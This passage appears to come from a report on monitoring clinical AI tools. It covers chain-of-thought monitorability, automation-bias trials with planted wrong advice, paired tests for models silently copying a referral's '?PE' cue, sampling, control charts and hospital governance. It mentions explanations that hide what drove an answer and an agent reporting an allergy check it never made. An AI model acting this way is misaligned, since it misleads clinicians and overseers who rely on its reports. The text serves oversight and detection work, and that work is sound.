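"Partial" usually means that a company reported on only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of with the model, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Even companies with full marks can't be compared with each other, because they use different tasks, conditions and measures. Davies and Bearman chose their indicators by scoring 21 candidates themselves, and they say close rankings are only indicative. The figures they audited come mostly from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can rarely repeat.

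Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers have already given raw chains of thought to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment. Hospitals are not on the list, although researchers at a university hospital might qualify.

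### When the hospital sees only a summary

A published monitorability score applies to the raw chain of thought, so a hospital that receives only a summary cannot tell from the score which faults a reader of that summary can catch.

Suppose 100 patients whose referral notes all ended in "?PE" are diagnosed with PE, and the cue decided 25 of the diagnoses. If the raw reasoning mentions the referral in 80% of those 25 cases, and the summary keeps the mention 60% of the time, then 12 of the 25 summaries mention the referral and 13 don't. If 20% of the other 75 summaries also mention it, that is 15 that do and 60 that don't. The cue therefore decided 13 of the 73 diagnoses whose summaries don't mention the referral, or about 18%, compared with 25% of all the diagnoses.

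Of the 73 summaries that don't mention the referral, the cue would have decided the diagnosis in 13 (18%). The physician could have put the chance at 25% before reading any summary, so the lack of a mention offers very little reassurance. Of the 27 summaries that mention the referral, the cue would have decided the diagnosis in 12 (44%). A mention is therefore a better reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that the cue decided the diagnosis.

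A hospital can measure this for its own tool. In the invented cue test, 45 diagnoses changed to PE when the tester added "?PE", and another 20 were PE even without it. The tester could take 20 of the changed cases and the 20 unchanged ones, remove the labels, and ask physicians to identify the changed diagnoses from the summaries alone. Guessing would get about 20 of the 40 right. If the physicians did no better, the summaries would not help them catch this fault, whatever the developer had published about the raw text.

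### Explanations attached to a biased model

Unlike a monitor, a clinician reads explanations with a patient waiting and an answer already on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

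Developers have long hoped that explanations would let doctors spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), before language models were common in hospitals. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged from written cases whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

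Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they used a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop. This result is now old, and it concerns image explanations. Written explanations might be easier to question than images, or they might be more persuasive.

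### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues described their plan for a trial with language models in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

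Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the two groups reasoned equally well on those, the unadjusted drop in reasoning score on the flawed cases was about 23 points, twice the 11.6-point drop across all cases.

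The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It does show that flawed advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training. The physicians in the flawed group did not know that half of the advice they received was wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

Experience somewhat helps readers catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very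 experienced ones.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at when doctors change their minds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

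The citations' apparent support made a large difference. The table covers only decisions in which the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

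When a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the comparison isn't randomised, so it can't rule out that sources look supportive mainly on questions where the wrong answer is tempting anyway. But the pattern fits the earlier warning about plausibility. The physicians sensibly used the citations to judge which answers to trust, so misleading citations led them to trust wrong answers.

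In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians' opinion of a model's reasoning carried over to its answer. When they liked the reasoning trace, they ranked the final output first in 153 of 265 cases. When they rejected the trace, they ranked the output lower in 49 of 50. The study also found that physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones.

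### What physicians and lay readers noticed

Patients also read these explanations, often with no doctor present. In their last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer the same 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
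|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay raters: whether the advice was actionable | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

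The physicians rated the models differently on accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the lay ratings barely distinguished the models is true of trust, but the lay raters found ChatGPT's advice clearly more actionable. They also found the least accurate model the easiest to understand.

The physicians rated the three models almost identically on logical consistency. This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because that rating is the closest to a judgement of the reasoning. In the hint experiment, the same models had differed greatly in how often they disclosed a wrong hint. The tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a reader who sees only a coherent answer has no obvious way to detect that kind of difference. The rating experiment had only five physicians,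 most of them still in training, and agreement among the raters was only moderate.

### The clinician as a safeguard

A common response to these problems is that a clinician makes the final decision. The best argument for relying on this starts with the clinician knowing things the model does not. The emergency physician can look at the patient's legs, which nobody can do in a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. The trials also plant many more errors than a decent tool would make. Doctors do not follow advice blindly, either. In Chanda and colleagues' study, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, and they corrected nearly five answers for each one they changed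 from right to wrong.

That shows that the AI helped the physicians, but not that the physicians were a good check on the AI, as a safeguard must be. The published counts are enough to work out whether they were.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right at the end | 577 | 31 |

The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, so their review stopped about a third of its errors. In the 44 decisions where both were wrong at first, no physician ended up right. The physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where the AI had been right. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 87.5%, compared with the physicians' 82.6%.

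The questions were exam-style and came from public collections that the model may have been trained on, so the result doesn't show that the physicians should have left the answers to the model. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, the same system scored only 62.2% with one version of the underlying model. But other trials have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which collaborating with an AI worked better than using conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

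A clinician is therefore a good safeguard against some faults and a poor one against others. If the explanation cites leg swelling that the patient doesn't have, a clinician can easily catch the error at the bedside. But a diagnosis copied from the referral looks the same as one reached from the findings, so a clinician can't detect the copying by examining one patient, however carefully. A doctor who sees a few such patients a month also can't tell that the AI is right only 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Even an excellent clinician is not a sufficient check on the last two faults.

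### Designs that may help

One design has the physician record a diagnosis before the software shows its own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice, probably because physicians find it harder to overlook a conflict with a diagnosis they have just written down. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how many more right answers physicians would have given up in that order.

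Designers can also make explanations quicker to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. For the invented patient, the display could put the nurse's words about the legs next to the claim "left leg swollen". A physician could compare the two in a few seconds, with far less work than judging a paragraph of argument.

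A third approach is to warn the physician about particular answers. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks. They also saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

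The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light, and the light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. But if all three had read "?PE" in the referral note, they might have shown a green light for a diagnosis copied from it.

The physician has usually read that note as well. Asking the physician for a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer protects against the AI's influence, but the family doctor's guess may already have shaped the diagnosis. To get an independent judgement, a hospital would have to ask for it before the physician opened the referral, which is seldom practical in an emergency department.

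## How a hospital can detect systematic mismatches

A hospital that compares hundreds of cases can discover that a tool copies diagnoses from referral notes, which a clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot. Hospitals are most likely to find systematic mismatches, whose rate depends on an identifiable condition such as a patient group, a note template or a model version. These mismatches recur whenever the condition does, so a hospital that has identified the condition can look for more of them there.

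### How an average hides a fault

Suppose an AI scribe writes an invented examination into 2% of its notes. The rate could be 2% for every kind of consultation. It could also be 10% for telephone consultations, which make up a tenth of the total, and about 1.1% for the rest:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 2%.

A hospital that saw only the average could not tell these situations apart, even though one in ten telephone notes in the second situation describes an examination that nobody carried out.

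Real error rates are uneven too. In Fox and colleagues' comparison of scribes, 31.3% of notes had an error overall, but the rate was 43.4% for recorded British primary-care consultations, 28.3% for American outpatient visits and less than 20% for scenarios the researchers wrote. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary from ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford's hospitals built to answer questions about a patient's record. Half of the summaries had one or none, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7.

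The kind of error sometimes suggests which condition to test. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a physicians' review of 1,469 records from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. The physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of the records, most often acronyms or drug names that the model had expanded wrongly. A hospital with that result would want to compare the model's performance on notes with many abbreviations and notes with few.

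### Logging each case

The hospital can only compare cases if it has kept the details. For each one, it should log:

- the complete input, including any documents the software retrieved
- the model version, the standing instructions and the settings
- the answer, the explanation and the stated confidence
- every tool call and what it returned
- what the clinician did with the answer
- the conditions it may later want to compare, such as the ward, the note template and the type of consultation

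A fault that looks like the model's may come from its input. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London rated summaries from a vendor's app and scored some low because of apparent dosing errors. The developers found that the model had never had access to the medication information the clinicians expected.

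A version number may be hard to get. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested provided one, so the researchers could only record the date of each note. A hospital without a version number can log the date and rerun a fixed set of test cases every week or two, since it may not otherwise learn of an update.

A tool's settings can change while its model stays the same. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a tool that searches one patient's record and cites its sources. In May 2026, 31.7% of Scout's tasks searched the patient's entire history (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. A change like this could make summaries omit a blood clot from five years ago, and a hospital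 that logged only the model version couldn't explain the omission.

Hospitals can see which faults reached the patient's record by checking what the clinician did with the tool's output. The Kenyan reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals automatically track how often clinicians edit or accept a tool's output. But a low edit rate is ambiguous. The Kenyan clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters, which could mean that they agreed with it or that they had not considered the advice.

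A hospital needs only the log to catch an agent that reports an allergy check it never made. Detecting invented findings, undisclosed use of a referral note or poor calibration requires the further steps below.

### Paired cases before launch and after each update

Next, the hospital assembles a fixed set of its own archived cases and prepares three versions of each: the original, one with a cue such as "?PE" added, and one with a finding cited in the AI's explanation removed. The cue should go in the referral letter, where it would usually appear, and not in the chat window. The hospital runs every version through the AI before launch and after each update, and repeats the original to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

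Because the cases stay the same, the hospital can compare two versions of a model case by case. Suppose that, without the cue, both the old and the new version give a diagnosis other than pulmonary embolism (PE) in 180 cases. With "?PE" added, the old version switches to PE in 45 of them and the new one in 70, including 30 that switch under both. That leaves 15 cases that switch only under the old version and 40 only under the new one. If the update had made no difference, these 55 cases should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, so the new version almost certainly relies more on the referral.

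These tests can catch silent copying, cited findings that have no effect on the answer, and unstable answers. They miss problems involving cues that nobody thought to plant or kinds of patients not in the set. The hospital should add new cases as it discovers new faults, and keep the old ones so results remain comparable.

Stanford already does part of this for ChatEHR's automated tasks, such as identifying patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each task, it keeps a set of cases with clinician-checked answers and reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. It also extracts some of the same patients' records again from time to time, which can expose a failure in data retrieval or a change in how staff document care. These reruns measure whether the answers are right. Shah and colleagues do not describe running versions of these cases with a planted cue or a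 missing finding.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) comes closer to a paired test. It put the same questions to a model in two wordings, and in 38 of 1,664 pairs (2.3%), one answer was right and the other wrong. That rate is low, but the questions were about facts in the hospital records, so the wording should not have affected whether the answers were right.

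### Reviewing a random sample

Archived cases cannot show what happens to current patients, so physicians also need to review a random sample of live outputs against the record. Users' complaints cannot replace this review. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,729 interactions with a record-linked model at an academic medical centre and found that users had rated only 1,196 of them (1.6%) with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Residents used the tool often but rarely gave feedback, while nurses gave it much more readily, so a fault that mainly affected residents' questions could easily go unreported.

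The reviewer should read the record and write down the important findings before seeing the output, because a reviewer who has just read "no problems found" may search the record less thoroughly. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), the clinician who evaluated the system saw its output first. The system appeared to have identified all 206 patients whose prescriptions needed attention, but the paper acknowledges that this order probably inflated agreement between the clinician and the system.

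Two people should review each case independently, at least at first. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared two manual reviews of the same 50 clinical cases and found that they differed on at least one judgement in 38. Each review covered several questions, so the reviewers may still have agreed on most judgements, but one reviewer's verdict is not a fixed standard. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with a correction for chance, such as kappa. The correction matters when faults are rare, because two reviewers who each pass 98% of outputs will agree on about 96% of them even if they never flag the same one.

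A hospital can take extra cases from high-risk uses, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose reviewers check 100 telephone notes and 100 other notes, and find faults in 10 and 1. The raw rate is 11 out of 200, or 5.5%. Telephone notes make up only a tenth of all notes, so the hospital's overall rate is about

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

This step catches unsupported findings. It also catches omissions if the reviewers list the important facts first. Reviewers cannot tell whether a well-supported finding influenced the answer, so they will miss cases where the AI copied its answer from a referral and its stated reasoning leaves that out.

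### How many reviews are enough

A hospital that finds no faults in 300 random reviews can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* reviews without a fault is roughly 3/*n*.

The limit is much weaker for a subgroup. If 30 of the 300 notes came from telephone consultations, the upper limit for those notes is about 9.5%. The clean sample would at best barely rule out the invented scribe's telephone problem.

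To detect a rise from a rate of *p*₀ to *p*₁, a hospital needs about

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

reviews. The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks only for increases, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its power). For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives 190. It is an approximation, because faults come in whole numbers. An exact calculation for 200 reviews, with an alarm at eight faults, gives a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and 79% power.

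Monitoring repeats this test every month, so false alarms accumulate. With a 4.9% chance each time, a hospital would have one about every 20 months even if nothing changed. A control chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, uses a stricter limit. The hospital plots each month's fault rate and investigates when it exceeds

*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the usual rate and *n* is the number of reviews that month. With a usual rate of 2% and 200 reviews, the limit is 4.97%, so the alarm comes at ten faults.

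| | Alarm at 8 faults | Alarm at 10 faults |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the rate stays at 2% | About one in 20 months | About one in 11 years |
| Chance of an alarm each month if the rate is 5% | 79% | 55% |

The stricter chart is slower, but it would still detect a lasting rise to 5% within three months about 91% of the time. For a fault that could kill a patient, a hospital might reasonably prefer the faster chart, even though it would lead to more wasted investigations.

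A chart of the overall fault rate is poor at detecting systematic mismatches. If the rate stayed at 2% for all other notes, the rate for telephone notes would have to reach 32% before the overall rate reached 5%. A separate chart for telephone notes detects such a rise far better. If there are 100 telephone notes a month and the usual rate is 2%, the alarm is set at seven faults, and a rise to 10% would trigger it in 88% of months.

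The chart should count outputs with at least one fault, not individual faults. Fox and colleagues' 618 findings came from about 265 distinct errors, because different searches often found the same error. A chart of findings could jump because a reviewer started listing the same mistake twice.

### Correcting a judge model's count

Physicians might read 200 outputs a month, while a judge model can read all of them. Its count needs correcting, because it misses some faults and flags some sound outputs. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity), so that its false-alarm rate is 5%. If it flags 8% of all outputs, the estimated fault rate is

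(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04,

or 4%. Half of the apparent rate disappears.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the hospital has to estimate by having physicians review outputs that the judge has also assessed. If the judge flagged 10 of 200 outputs that the physicians considered sound, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The corrected fault rate would be 6.5% if the false-alarm rate were 3%, and zero if it were 8% or more. Physicians therefore have to check many hundreds of sound outputs before the hospital can use the judge to estimate the fault rate precisely, but the judge can help find suspicious cases much sooner.

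Automated reviewers and clinicians can report very different error rates. In a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians could have missed errors, so either figure may have been closer to the truth.

A judge model can also make a systematic mismatch appear where none exists. Ahmad and colleagues had a judge model score 103 summaries, and some got very low marks for completeness. When the researchers read those summaries, they found that the marks were low mainly because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence. A template that used the name only once would have looked dangerously incomplete. Before acting on a difference between two templates, a hospital should measure the judge's error rates separately for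 each, or have physicians read a sample from both.

### Linking outcomes to stated confidence

To check calibration, the hospital compares the AI's stated confidence in each case with the diagnosis later confirmed. This can reveal overconfidence and differences in calibration between groups, but it cannot test the AI's explanation.

A hospital learns many outcomes late or never. Suppose the tool diagnosed PE in 200 patients, each time with 90% confidence. After 30 days, a scan or another test has settled the diagnosis for 140 of them, and the tool was right about 119 (85%). The other 60 had no such test. The tool's accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 59.5%, if it was wrong about all 60, to 89.5%, if it was right about all of them, so the available data are compatible with both serious overconfidence and good calibration.

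The patients without an outcome are unlikely to resemble the rest, because doctors order scans for the patients who worry them most. A hospital can narrow the range by following up a random sample of the patients without an outcome. If it traces 30 of the 60 and the tool was right about 24 of those 30 (80%), it can estimate that the tool was right about 48 of the 60. The estimate for all 200 patients is then (119 + 48)/200, or about 84%.

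Delay can also distort a monthly chart. A scan that shows a clot settles the diagnosis within hours, but it may take weeks to be reasonably sure that an unscanned patient did not have one. The latest month would therefore contain too many confirmed clots and make the tool look better than it is. The hospital should wait until every patient in a month has had the full follow-up period, so the effect of a January update might not appear in the calibration figures until March, although the paired cases can give a warning on the first day.

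The tool can also influence the outcome it is later compared with. If a physician accepts the tool's diagnosis of PE and enters it as the final diagnosis without a scan, the tool will appear correct. A radiologist's report is a better reference, particularly if the radiologist did not see the tool's answer.

### Searching for the condition

Once it has reviews and outcomes, the hospital can compare fault rates across conditions. Unell and colleagues' results suggest including the user's role, the department and the model. They trained a program to predict, before the model had answered, whether the user would reject the answer. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, a program given those three details scored 0.719, which was 16% higher than one given only the text of the question. Rejection evidently depends on who is asking and where, but it is not the same as error, since users may reject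 a correct answer because it is too long.

A hospital that makes enough comparisons will find a difference by chance. If it tests 20 conditions that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will get one false alarm on average and has a 64% chance of at least one. Lowering the risk for each comparison to 0.25% would keep the overall risk at about 5%, but the hospital would then miss many real differences in small groups.

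A more practical approach is to treat an alarm from a subgroup as a suspicion and test it on new cases. Suppose the records suggest that one note template produces more faults than the usual 2%. Reviewers could check 60 new notes that use the template and confirm the problem if at least four have a fault. A template with a true fault rate of 2% would reach that threshold about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would reach it 86% of the time. The notes must be new because the faults that raised the suspicion may have been a run of bad luck, and counting them again would bias the test.

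This search can find only conditions that someone has logged. If the faults occur when patients speak through an interpreter, but the records do not mention interpreters, the faults will look random.

### What hospitals have found so far

Published monitoring of language models in everyday clinical use is still sparse. The table shows three of the larger examples.

| | Volume | Who or what checked the outputs | Main findings |
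|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, Stanford, September to December 2025 | 16,427 conversations | A judge model checked 719 summaries from a 10% sample | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| Scout, Duke, September 2025 to August 2026 | 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users | Clinicians evaluated tasks, and developers tested the software | Two defects, both since corrected |
| Decision support in Kenya, July to September 2024 | 1,469 records reviewed | A panel of physicians | Hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters and harmful recommendations in 7.8% |

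Stanford's figures depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was instructed to reject any fact that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge. The hospital had applied the same method to 447 summaries during a pilot in July 2025. Those averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each, compared with 2.33 after the launch. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone because the same method produced both, and it gives no sign that quality fell when the tool reached many more users. Manual review of the pilot summaries found that the typical errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, and actions attributed to the wrong person.

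Clinicians at Duke noticed one of its two systematic defects in April 2026, while evaluating a discharge-summary task. The model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors document medication could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, first for that task and later for all users.

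The other defect appeared in testing in May. The part of Scout that retrieves evidence could fail partway through a task, after the software had checked that evidence existed. Scout could then, in principle, have written an answer without evidence. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every deployment.

Neither discovery came from reviewing a random sample of live outputs. Duke's experience is good evidence for testing with expert reviewers before wider use, but we can't tell from it how many faults reached clinicians afterwards, and Yeh and colleagues say they have no complete record of incidents. In an earlier trial of Scout, reviewers checked 187 claims by hand and found none fabricated. By the rule above, the upper limit on the fabrication rate is about 1.6%.

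Duke also requires more evidence as a saved instruction spreads to more users. An instruction used by a handful of people must succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of at least five test cases. With only five cases, all must succeed, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Wider use requires at least 30 evaluated runs. If none fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Only instructions that Duke has approved for everyone need continuing automated checks, and 2 of the 752 had reached that stage. For personal instructions, Duke relies on the user to check every output. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

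Evidence on live monitoring is also thin for older prediction tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, describes a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that researchers followed for 19 weeks after its introduction. Its discrimination averaged about 0.70 and varied between 0.66 and 0.74. A chart of discrimination alone would not reveal a change in calibration. The same review reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and that most of those did not continuously check for changes in performance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found that the strongest evidence came from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and often in radiology.

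### Which parts hospitals have tried

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Logging inputs, outputs and feedback | Routine use at Duke and Stanford |
| Rerunning local cases after a model update | Routine use at Stanford, to check accuracy |
| Adding cues and removing cited findings | Laboratory experiments, mostly with exam questions |
| Sampling live outputs | Stanford, with a judge model; Kenya, with physicians reviewing past records |
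| Blind review by two people | Research audits |
| Linking outcomes to a language model's stated confidence | Research datasets |
| Comparing conditions | Unell and colleagues, using users' feedback in place of errors |
| Control charts and correction of a judge's count | Established statistics, applied here to invented numbers |

The tests of whether an explanation is faithful are the least proven in practice, so it is uncertain how well a paired test on archived cases predicts how a tool will behave with live patients.

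A hospital can check the result of a paired test against its own records. Suppose the test suggests that a tool copies "?PE" from the referral. Among patients seen in routine use who turned out not to have PE, the tool should then have diagnosed PE more often when the referral suspected it. If it did so for 24 of 80 patients with "?PE" in the referral (30%) and 16 of 200 without it (8%), the records support the test result. The records would not be enough on their own, because patients whose doctors suspect a clot tend to look more like patients who have one. The paired test rules out that explanation by keeping the patient the same, and the records show how many people the fault affects.

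## Who runs the monitoring and what follows an alarm

A paired test can show that the pulmonary embolism (PE) tool has begun to copy more diagnoses from referral notes. The test protects patients only if someone is responsible for reading the result and has the authority to restrict the tool.

### What hospitals do now

TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes how Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, gives this work to a dedicated, independent assurance laboratory. The laboratory tests higher-risk AI tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, advises the governance team on whether to introduce each tool, and monitors the tools in use. Mount Sinai has more than 100 live AI uses and built about a third of them itself. For a single tool, staff may have to map the workflow, design and run the tests, and set up the monitoring.

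Inova, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. It used to track them in spreadsheets and collect vendors' performance reports, which were too different to compare. It has since worked with the company Signal 1 on a shared monitoring platform, which Mount Sinai is now trying on four very different tools. Staff start with a standard set of measures for each type of AI and add what the particular tool needs. Inova's chief data and AI officer estimates that the standard set covers about 95% of what is typically needed, but this estimate is not independent because Inova helped develop the platform.

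Signal 1 suggests measuring whether a text-generating tool's output is complete and supported by the source information. The company's examples do not include a test of whether the tool's stated reasons influenced its answer, so a hospital that wanted one would have to add it.

More than half of US hospitals monitored their AI tools in 2024, but few clinicians seem to know of rules for checking the output. TechTarget's *Survey* reports a March 2026 poll of 355 US physicians and nurses, in which 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, 35%, or about one in ten of everyone polled, knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of its output. The poll measured awareness, so some other organisations may have had policies that their staff had not seen.

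People responsible for safety are also often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% did not know. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may over-represent people with an incident to report, but the large share who did not know is what one would expect where nobody checks systematically.

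*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies, which it does not name, and concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. It bases this on the finding that none of the 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. But a hospital may have had a mechanism that the study did not report, particularly if the researchers were writing about development and finished soon after launch, so the finding is better evidence of a gap in the literature than of what hospitals do.

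Published guidance has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating clinical decision support, and none of their frameworks suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after a product reaches the market.

### Who does what

The hospital first needs an inventory of its AI tools. It should list each tool's vendor and version, the wards that use it, the documents it receives and any restrictions on its use. The inventory has to include AI features added to software the hospital already owns, since the hospital may never have made a separate decision to buy them.

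Each tool also needs a named clinical owner. For the PE tool, this could be an emergency physician who uses it, knows how referrals reach it, and can restrict it the same day. The owner will often be the person who argued for buying the tool, so other people should review its outputs. These reviewers should not report to the project's leaders or depend on the vendor for their data.

A committee needs the authority to suspend a tool even if the department that uses it objects. In November 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The PE tool runs at night, when committees don't meet, so the hospital should also let a duty manager switch it off.

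Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. The owner, the duty manager or the committee's chair could each restrict the PE tool acting alone, but only the full committee could lift the restriction. An unnecessary pause is only a few days' inconvenience if staff can still work without the tool, so the hospital should make sure that they can.

### One alarm from start to finish

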